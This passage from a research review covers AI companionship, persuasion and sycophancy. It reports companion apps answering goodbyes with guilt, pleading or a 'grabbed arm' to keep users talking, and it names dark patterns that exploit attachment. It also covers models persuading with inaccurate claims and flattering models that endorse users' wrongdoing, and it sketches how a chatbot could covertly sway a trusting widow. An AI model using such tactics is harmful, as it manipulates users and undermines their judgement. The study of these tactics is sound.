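The steering vector changes every part of relationship-seeking at once, so the trial can't show which part makes people attached. It did test memory separately. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember their conversations, participants gave 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. Although they noticed the memory, it had no effect on how much they liked the model and little effect on attachment. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a friendly one were more likely to think that it remembered them, so a model with the right tone may not need to recall personal details.

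The topic of conversation sometimes mattered more than the model's manner. Personal conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points and disclosure by 6.7, about three times the effect of relationship-seeking. This is partly to be expected, because people have little need to confide when discussing a subject like rail policy. But the result suggests that a fairly plain chatbot could become a confidant simply because someone talks to it about their troubles.

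Copying a user's style seems to do no good, at least in the one direct test. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, had 162 American adults chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot. For some, the chatbot followed a fixed instruction to be helpful, friendly and moderately formal. For the others, before each reply, a program analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and gave the chatbot a new instruction, such as to adopt a casual tone. People rated the chatbot that adapted as less adaptive than the fixed one (3.74 out of 5, against 4.14), less personal and less satisfying. Ratings of rapport and trust were also lower, but not significantly.

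Brandt and Wang suspect that the changing instructions made the chatbot seem inconsistent, as if it kept slipping out of character, but they didn't test this explanation. Their logs suggest that the two versions matched users' style equally well on average. The adaptive one only kept up its matching for longer, while the fixed one drifted away. Since models pick up some of a user's style without instruction, the experiment may have compared ordinary mirroring with ordinary mirroring plus interference from the changing instructions. The result is evidence against a clumsy way of adding mimicry, but it is weak evidence about the mirroring that chatbots do anyway.

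The same experiment tested whether people feel closer to a chatbot when they help create it. Some participants had no picture of the chatbot, some picked an animal from a gallery, and some described a character for an image model to draw. Those who designed their own character reported more rapport than those who picked an animal (3.96 against 3.53). But neither group differed significantly from the people with no picture, so picking from the gallery may have reduced rapport.

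A partner's personal disclosures may build closeness more than responsiveness does. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 German university students answered a series of questions and read a stranger's answers to the same questions. These came either from real students or from characters invented by PaLM 2, an older Google model. When the questions were personal and participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale). There was no significant difference with small talk.

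The AI's characters used more words about themselves, their feelings and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who did so. Participants also disclosed slightly more in return. This matches the spiral of disclosure that Reis and Shaver described, except that the partner never responded to anything the participant said, because every answer had been written in advance. Participants may still have felt that the partner was responding to them. The study used only six AI characters and six students, all the same age, so the result may partly depend on which students wrote the answers.

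### Feeling heard, and knowing by what

When Kleinert and colleagues told participants that their partner was an AI, the participants felt less close to it after the conversation (3.72 against 4.17), regardless of who had actually written the answers. Their feeling of closeness still rose by about a point during the conversation.

Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found a similar pattern in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), where the replies did respond to what people had written. They varied both who wrote each reply and who the recipient believed had written it. According to USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, an account from the researchers' business school, AI replies made people feel more heard than replies from untrained humans, but believing a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard by about the same amount. *Third-party evaluators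 perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that people therefore felt equally heard by AI and humans when replies were accurately labeled.

The AI's advantage seems to have come partly from acknowledging feelings and holding back on practical suggestions, where people tend to rush to give advice. The comparison is with untrained strangers, so it doesn't show that an AI would do better than a counsellor or an old friend.

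People may also rate AI replies higher and still prefer a person. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* points out that most experiments assign people to an AI or a human, whereas in everyday life they choose. Telling people that they are talking to an AI therefore gives only weak protection against attachment. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew throughout that they were talking to an AI and still became more attached to it.

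### Comfort for lonely people

For someone with nobody to talk to, feeling heard by a program may be much better than not feeling heard. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, cite earlier work by De Freitas and others which found that AI companions eased loneliness and that feeling heard explained the effect. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes another experiment, in which people benefited from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes whether they thought their partner was an AI or a person.

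Regular users give more everyday reasons. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, collected diaries, chat transcripts and interviews from 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least weekly. All 24 mentioned convenience, such as getting an answer at once or at any hour. Most also mentioned useful advice, positive feelings, and fewer worries about privacy or being judged than with people. They said they came to trust the AI partly because personalisation made it feel familiar. Kirk and colleagues' result on memory suggests that some of this familiarity may come from the friendly tone rather than personalisation.

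These users had chosen to keep using AI for support, so the study missed people who tried it and gave up. It also excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health. It can show what satisfied users value, but not how often AI support helps.

This is consistent with the finding that friendly models brought no lasting benefit. Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of British adults, most of whom may not have been lonely enough to improve much. They also mainly compared friendly models with distant ones, and a lonely person might gain something from daily conversation with either. The trial weakens the case for relationship-seeking specifically. If a lonely person benefits from being able to talk and from replies that take their feelings seriously, the AI may not also need to claim that it missed them.

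### When a user says goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues focused mainly on what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. Many apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their makers have a reason to keep people talking. A goodbye also signals exactly when a user is about to leave. In three datasets, users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones.

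The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified the replies. They found emotional manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 27% of Character.ai's and 14% of Chai's. The overall rate for these five apps was 37%. They found none in the replies of the sixth, Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation. Companions most often complained that the user was leaving too soon. Others said they would suffer, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. Some described grabbing the user by the arm.

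The zero for Flourish shows that an app can hold friendly conversations without clinging farewells. How far the other companies intended them is less clear. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will act jealous. A model could also pick up these farewells from fiction, or from training that rewards long conversations. But a company can count them as easily as the researchers did, and decide whether to leave them in.

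De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with a neutral goodbye or one of five lines based on those from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one such exchange and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

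| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

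Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell, but neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra time or messages. The hint made people curious, and everyone who replied to it wanted to know what Jessie had to say. The other lines often made people angry, and they stayed to object. Many people were being polite. One offered to come back after eight that evening, after Jessie described grabbing their arm. In 250 of the conversations that continued, 43% of people answered courteously and 75% repeated that they were leaving.

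These people had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes, so attachment can't explain much of this. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after five minutes as after fifteen. It seems to rely on ordinary curiosity and manners. Guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year, but the experiments didn't test that. The participants also had little reason to hurry, since they were saying goodbye on the researchers' instructions.

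The last column of the table suggests that customers would penalize a company for some tactics but not others. Pleading and grabbing made people want to quit the app and warn others about it. The hint kept people longest, and the researchers detected no harm to the company from it, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply.

### Other ways to profit from closeness

*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes designs, including farewells, that exploit the impulse to build relationships so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. Its examples come from interviews with people in romances with AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and the researchers' own tests of Character.ai. One user complained that arguments with a companion used up the free messages quickly, "and then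 you have to pay". Another user's companion kept begging her not to forget it. Sometimes she comforted it, and sometimes she pressed the button for a new reply and felt guilty for doing so.

The seven patterns Hiniker and colleagues describe also include cutting users off from other people, treating a dull remark as a brave confession, praising everything the user says, and making users doubt their own judgement. Some appear in general-purpose chatbots. Claude and ChatGPT often praised a question, answered it and then offered to do more, which could help the user or just prolong the chat. The researchers give no counts, and several of the profit motives they suggest are guesses about what a company could do. They accept that rapport has legitimate uses, for example in a therapy chatbot, but think designers should pursue attachment only when it serves one of the user's specific goals.

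Apps can apply the same pressure through the buttons around a conversation. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots* reports on a catalogue of 37 dark patterns by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. When users try to leave the companion app Cute AI, it offers them the options "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". The group advises companies not to have chatbots respond to a goodbye with simulated distress or guilt by default.

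Some American states have begun to restrict how companion chatbots respond when children try to end a conversation. Laws in Washington and Oregon take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Operators in Washington must take reasonable measures to prevent responses to a departing minor such as simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) describes a similar ban on simulated distress in Oregon. The hint that kept adults talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments simulates none of these feelings, so it is less clear that either law would stop it.

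## Does rapport make an AI better at changing minds?

Most of us give a friend's opinion more weight than a stranger's, so a chatbot probably has more influence over someone who has grown attached to it. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether or not the methods are fair. Researchers have mostly tested AI persuasion on politics, by asking people what they think of a policy, having them chat with an AI that argues for one side, and then asking them again.

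Suppose the widow from the workshop supports a higher tax on inherited houses, and someone has instructed a chatbot to talk her out of it. According to the rapport hypothesis, the chatbot will do better if it first asks how she is and remembers the workshop, because she will lower her guard, explain why she really supports the tax, and find it awkward to disagree with something that has been kind to her. The studies of virtual agents that copy people's movements gave this idea some support, but their results were inconsistent. The rival hypothesis is that she changes her mind because the chatbot tells her things about the tax that she hadn't heard, so a brusque chatbot with the same facts would do just as well.

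Rapport and information could both help an AI persuade, but we would expect different results depending on which matters most. If it is rapport, a model should persuade better when it listens first or knows something about the user. If it is information, neither should help much, and a model limited to short messages should be much less persuasive.

### Eight instructions for arguing

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average chat lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the final opinions of people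 who had these conversations and those of a control group who did not.

The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. The information instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. Others were to tell stories, point out that similar people already agreed, fit the argument to the user's moral values, or use methods from parliamentary debate. One described all these strategies and let the model choose.

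The eighth instruction, deep canvassing, comes closest to a test of rapport. It required the model to draw out the other person's views and listen to them at length before offering any argument. The method comes from door-to-door campaigning, where the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported in 2016 that it durably reduced prejudice against transgender people.

The information instruction worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction, which just told the model to be persuasive. The average difference between the two across the experiments was 2.29 points. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Deep canvassing and appealing to the user's moral values both did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

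Personalisation, which here means giving the model information about the user in advance, added only 0.43 points. In the simplest version, the model saw the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. In more complex versions, the researchers also used details such as age, education and party in training. No version added more than a point. But a model without this information can still learn about the user from the chat, so the experiment measures only the effect of having it in advance.

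Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, such as a figure or a statement about what a law does. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to persuade better, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion.

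In one part of the study, the researchers trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. With two open models from Meta, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and added about one claim per conversation. The extra claims fit the information hypothesis. But the reward model could have learned to choose kind replies without being told to, if kindness were an easy way to change minds, and it may have done so, since the analysis counted claims and not kindness.

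Only 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it had the information instruction, compared with 78% otherwise. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up its evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Still, someone who changes their mind after hearing 25 claims, ten of them wrong, isn't necessarily better informed.

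A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written on the same issue, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. This result is harder to assign to either hypothesis, because the back-and-forth may have created some rapport, but it also let the model answer the person's objections and make many more claims.

Persuasiveness also depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Models differ in both manner and knowledge, and this ranking can't show which of the two produced the difference.

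### AI against debaters and canvassers

If listening and charm persuade people, skilled human persuaders should have an advantage over a machine that recites facts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited several kinds of human persuader and offered them cash prizes of up to £1,000. In the first three experiments, participants chatted by text about one of ten British policies, usually for about 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. All the models had the information instruction from the earlier work.

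| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Crowd workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | Four days' notice and about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | Choice of issues and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a tool that let them study the AI | 9.7 |
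| AI | The information instruction | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The researchers then made the AI write messages about as short and as slow as the coached debaters'. An ordinary AI message had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater's had 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). People talked with the slower AI for about as many turns as with the ordinary one, so bored participants leaving doesn't explain the lost lead.

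It did make fewer claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they changed minds, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt a partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were wrong.

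These results strongly favour information, but a simple count of claims doesn't quite explain why the slower AI and the coached debaters tied. Coaching raised the debaters' average by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, to between four and five per conversation. The AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters must have persuaded people more per claim, perhaps because they chose better claims or because people found them easier to talk to.

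The participants' ratings of their partners can also be interpreted in more than one way. Slowing the AI down lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. It lowered their sense of being understood by 7 points and their enjoyment by 6. Hackenburg and colleagues take the larger drops as a sign that information was what the AI had lost. That is reasonable, but the faster AI was both more informative and better at making people feel understood, and the experiment didn't vary these separately.

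The human persuaders also said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the partner's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. But people chose their own strategies, so those who relied less on facts may have been worse persuaders to begin with, or may have met more stubborn partners. A field experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues cite avoids some of this doubt. In that experiment, adding skilled, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive.

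In the fourth experiment, participants talked about the charity Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for it. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give away. Those who talked to the canvassers gave about 7p more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

The AI was again instructed to provide information, this time about what a donation achieves. But participants also rated it as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. They rated it higher on every persuasive technique the researchers asked about, most of all on getting them to form a concrete plan to give. Some of these ratings may be inflated, since people who have just been persuaded may speak well of whoever persuaded them. Even so, the AI may have outdone the canvassers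 on rapport as well as information. Earlier work by some of the same researchers gives another reason for caution, finding that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action and that a conversation's effect on opinion could be unrelated to its effect on behaviour.

### Greetings, praise and emojis

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Personalized to Persuade*, keeping the arguments the same and changing only the AI's manner. The 407 participants, all in Britain, considered an invented city, Harborview, that was planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants said whether they approved and how much confidence they had in the experts, from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, which always argued that the experts had exaggerated.

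The assistant was warm with half the participants, opening with a greeting, praising the question and adding emojis. Separately, for half of them it tailored its explanations to their job, studies or hobbies. With someone who had a background in nursing, for instance, it might say it would draw on that background and then use analogies from hospital work. The counterarguments were the same in every condition.

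The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone reduced the drop in people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points. Adding both reduced it by only 3.6 points, a difference that could easily be chance. People's decisions hardly varied between assistants. Of those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the chat.

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations, none of which they tested. A cool manner may suggest competence, which people want in someone judging a flood budget. Praise may reveal that the assistant is trying to win people over. The analogies made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the barrier, which may have diluted the arguments. References to a person's hobbies may sound odd in a neutral voice and natural in a friendly one, which would explain why the two worked better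 together. When the researchers controlled for the length and readability of the answers, the separate losses from warmth and tailoring were no longer significant, but the effect of combining them was significant.

The experiment is good evidence against adding friendliness to an argument, but weaker evidence about rapport. The researchers gave participants a set of questions to ask, so the assistant often praised people for a question they hadn't written. Participants had no reason to confide in it or feel understood by it. Even the neutral assistants scored above the midpoint for warmth, presumably because the underlying model, GPT-5.4, is friendly by default, so the experiment only compared different degrees of warmth.

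A cheerful manner can also put people off by making an AI seem naive, even when they aren't suspicious of it. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) looked at transcripts from DebunkBot, a chatbot that argued with people who believed in conspiracy theories. The chatbot had reduced belief on average, but some users thought it was gullible. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows," one told it. These users were treating the program as a person, which rapport presumably requires, but they found it naive.

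### A friendly bystander and a gloomy fundraiser

Some experiments seem to show that a friendly manner persuades. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 Japanese participants chat with an AI that urged them to eat better. In three of the four groups, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener and began by raising doubts. Yuu accepted the advice at the third turn in two of these groups and never accepted it in the other.

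Yuu first had a friendly five-turn icebreaker chat about exercise, sleep or cleaning with one of the groups that saw it convinced and with the group that saw it stay unconvinced. Among people who saw Yuu accept the advice, those who had chatted with it beforehand changed their attitude by 0.43 points more on a five-point scale than those who hadn't.

But the participants had made friends with the bystander, Yuu, and not with the persuader, who took no part in the icebreaker. When Yuu chatted with participants and was then convinced, they didn't change significantly more than those who met the persuader alone. When Yuu chatted with them but remained unconvinced, they changed less than those who met the persuader alone. Perhaps people followed whatever their new acquaintance did. No group had an unconvinced Yuu without the icebreaker, so we can't tell whether the chat made its doubts more influential.

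The attitude measure also has a flaw. Sasaki and Inaba asked people beforehand how well they ate, and afterwards how well they would like to eat. Most people would like to eat better than they do, so some of the change in every group may only reflect that difference. Comparisons between the groups are more trustworthy because everyone answered the same questions.

The experiment suggests another way for a manipulator to use rapport. The chatbot that befriends the widow could let another program argue against the tax, listen alongside her, and then say that it had been wrong. Salesmen have long planted accomplices in crowds for the same purpose, and a language model can play that role cheaply.

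Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, tested personality more directly. They had 360 people talk for three minutes with a GPT-4o fundraiser for an invented wildlife charity. The fundraiser had eight versions, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each participant then said how much of a virtual €10 they would donate.

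People who felt closer to the fundraiser offered more, about €1 extra for each step on a seven-step scale of closeness. Offers also rose with trust in the fundraiser and belief in its competence. These correlations don't establish that rapport increased the offers, because the eight personalities didn't differ significantly in how much money they attracted, and participants rated the fundraiser only after deciding what to give. Someone who has just promised €8 has a reason to think well of the fundraiser, and generous people may rate everyone more highly.

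If anything, the results for the pessimistic fundraisers suggest the opposite. These fundraisers talked about loss and death and avoided mentioning hope. People trusted them less, thought them less competent and felt worse after talking to them, but offered slightly more money, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. If the result is real, an AI can be more persuasive while being less pleasant to talk to. But the evidence is weak, because the money was hypothetical and the effect was small.

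### Persuasion nobody asked for

In all these experiments, the AI had instructions to persuade. Most people who talk to a chatbot want a recipe, an explanation or some advice, and the chatbot has no such instructions. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasion in conversations like these. They took 40 popular posts from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of hard subjects, and turned each into an opening question. A language model then played the user in 15 different styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts, while five other models replied. The replying models had instructions to persuade in only half of the design.

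One of those five, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, also labelled all the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. Even without instructions, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one. An appeal to logic was by far the most common, appearing in 69% of replies. Of the popular human answers to the same Reddit posts, 63% used at least one technique and only 23% appealed to logic. People relied more on negative emotion and on the experience of someone they knew.

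The rate of nearly 100% may reflect a broad definition of persuasion. The audit counts giving a reason as an appeal to logic, so a model that explains why bread needs salt is "persuading". So is one that tells a depressed student that millions of other people have had the same illness, which counts as social proof. The human answers were forum comments, which are often jokes or one-liners. A program played the users, so the audit measures how models write and can't show that anyone changed their mind.

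In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53% of replies, compared with 20% overall, and compliments, affirmation and talk of working together were also more common. Replies also varied by model, with Alibaba's Qwen3 offering the most affirmation and positive emotion of the five. The style of the user's messages made little difference. So models seem to argue mainly with reasons when the subject is marketing or politics, and to offer more reassurance when someone is in distress. Most experiments on AI persuasion have used politics, where we expect information to matter most.

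When explicitly instructed to persuade, the models appealed to logic even more often, in 77% of replies, and selective framing also became more common. Prompts to reflect, in which the model invites the user to think the matter through, fell from about 21% to 4%. A user might notice this change, but only if they knew roughly how the model talks when it isn't trying to persuade.

### Could the experiments have missed rapport?

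Telling a chatbot to listen doesn't guarantee that users feel listened to. In the 2025 experiments, deep canvassing may have failed because it left less time for argument. A chat of seven exchanges that opens with three about the user's views has only four left for the argument, so it includes fewer claims. On a doorstep, a canvasser's willingness to stand and listen may also show that they care, whereas listening takes no effort for a program. The result does show that someone trying to persuade through a nine-minute chatbot conversation should spend it on facts, but not what would happen if the user already felt understood when the conversation began.

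Every model in these studies had also been through training that makes it agreeable. A basic instruction to be persuasive still produces a polite, attentive partner that responds to each point. The experiments therefore compare ordinary chatbot manners with those manners plus something extra, much as Yazan and colleagues compared some warmth with more. Persuasion could require some rapport but gain nothing from more. To test this, researchers would need a model that made the same claims coldly. Kirk and colleagues' steering vector could produce one, though researchers would have to check that it didn't also change the claims.

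Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the participants and their partners in their own work were strangers. They note that messages between friends can be unusually effective, and that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. They mean this as a limit on AI, but if people come to see an AI as a friend, as some in Kirk and colleagues' trial began to, the AI might gain the same advantage. Wardle and colleagues make a related complaint that most experiments in the field define persuasion as a short-term change of attitude, and that few measure how much people trust the AI before it starts to argue.

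Rapport could also matter by getting people to listen in the first place. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments hide rapport's possible effect on the first step because participants are paid to receive the message. Outside experiments, hardly anybody spends 14 minutes discussing inheritance tax with a chatbot designed to persuade them. Campaigns can send a chatbot to millions of people, but most will ignore it.

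People return to a companion AI because they like it, and the clinging farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept some of them in the conversation longer. Rapport might therefore affect whether people hear an argument at all, even if it doesn't make the argument more convincing. If so, the two hypotheses are compatible, because information would still be what persuades people once rapport has brought them into the conversation.

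### After months, and over months

Most of the opinion change in these experiments wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had discussed policy with the AI or a human five to ten months earlier, and 2,782 of them rated the issues again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave participants in the charity experiment a new bonus after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

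In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two follow-ups suggest that a single conversation loses more than half its effect within weeks and most of the rest within a year. A campaign that wanted to decide an election would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before the vote. But an AI companion that someone talks to every evening can repeat its arguments before the last effect has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research whether repeated conversations maintain a change in opinion or increase it.

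A chatbot could also try to persuade its users of a political opinion slowly and secretly, by arguing for it only when the subject came up. If persuasion depends on information, this should have little effect, because the chatbot would make few arguments. A company could make its chatbot raise the subject more often, but then users would be more likely to notice. This limit may not apply to a companion chatbot that people consult about their own lives, because its users raise the relevant subject every day.

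A policy is also an unusual subject for persuasion, because the widow could look up the facts about an inheritance tax or hear the other side on the radio. If a chatbot tells her that her son is after the house, or that it has found a safe place for her savings, she may have little to go on except how far she trusts it. A model may also seek her trust by agreeing with her, which could harden her existing views without moving her to new ones. In the simulated week-long romance scam, where the request was for an action rather than an opinion, the attentive model did win more compliance than people did.

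## What does constant agreement do to a person's judgement?

A chatbot with no instructions to persuade can still change what a user believes by agreeing with them. Suppose a widow suspects that her son wants her to sell the house so that he can get the money. The chatbot replies that her instincts make sense, as it would have done if she had called him generous. She may come away more sure of her suspicion and less inclined to phone him.

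Early tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether models would accept a false claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. The widow's question has no answer that anyone can look up. For cases like hers, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term social sycophancy, which means affirming users themselves, including their actions, outlook and self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, as when someone writes that they think they did something wrong and it replies, "You did what's right for you."

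### Measuring agreement against human advice

Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, either in popular Reddit comments or in advice columns. The models included GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, all in versions from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o then sorted the answers by whether they explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned, explicitly declined to, or took no clear stand. The endorsement rate was

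endorsing answers / (endorsing answers + answers that declined to endorse).

The human rate was 39%, and the models' rates ran from 77% to 94%.

News reports often give this result as 49%. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* calls a model "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's view, and the paper uses similar wording. But the figure is a difference in percentage points. On the advice questions, the models averaged about 87%, 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. The 49 appears to be the average of this gap and gaps of 51 and 47 points on two other sets of questions.

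The rate also leaves out every answer that takes no clear stand. According to the counts in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), that removes 68% of the human answers and 57% to 86% of the models' answers, depending on the model. Across all answers, explicit approval ranged from 11% to 40% among the models, compared with 12% for people. The most consistent difference was that the models rarely withheld approval explicitly, doing so in only 2% to 7% of their answers, compared with 19% for people.

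The second set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had condemned, and on average the models cleared the writer in 51% of them. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives a range from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. When one writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree, GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Tossing a coin would also have cleared half of the writers, so the average alone can't distinguish flattery from poor judgement. The third set consisted of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature, and had no human answers for comparison. Of the replies that either endorsed or opposed the act, 47% endorsed it.

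Users can easily miss this kind of agreement because it is rarely explicit. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of someone who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model's reply attributed this to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

### More certain and less sorry

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as someone Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict. One such person had told his family about his wife's pregnancy three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed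 either to agree or to disagree.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of agreement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone also varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, stated author also varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects are differences on seven-point scales between people who received agreeing replies and people who received disagreeing ones. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disagreeing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeing ones. Yet people rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

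The AI's verdict changed how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, informal tone made no significant difference to either. Nor did it matter whether people thought a person or an AI had written the reply, although they trusted the supposed AI less. Research on political conversations similarly found that what an AI says matters more than how it says it. The agreeing model also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain its effect.

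### Agreement compared with what?

In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues told the disagreeing model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared constant agreement with constant disagreement, and some of the difference may come from people backing down under criticism. The researchers left out a neutral model because people often took neutral replies as approval.

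In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with 3,285 people and four political topics. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbot also raised people's opinion of themselves on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants considered it unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. The one-sided facts the chatbot presented shifted people's attitudes, while its validation made the chat enjoyable.

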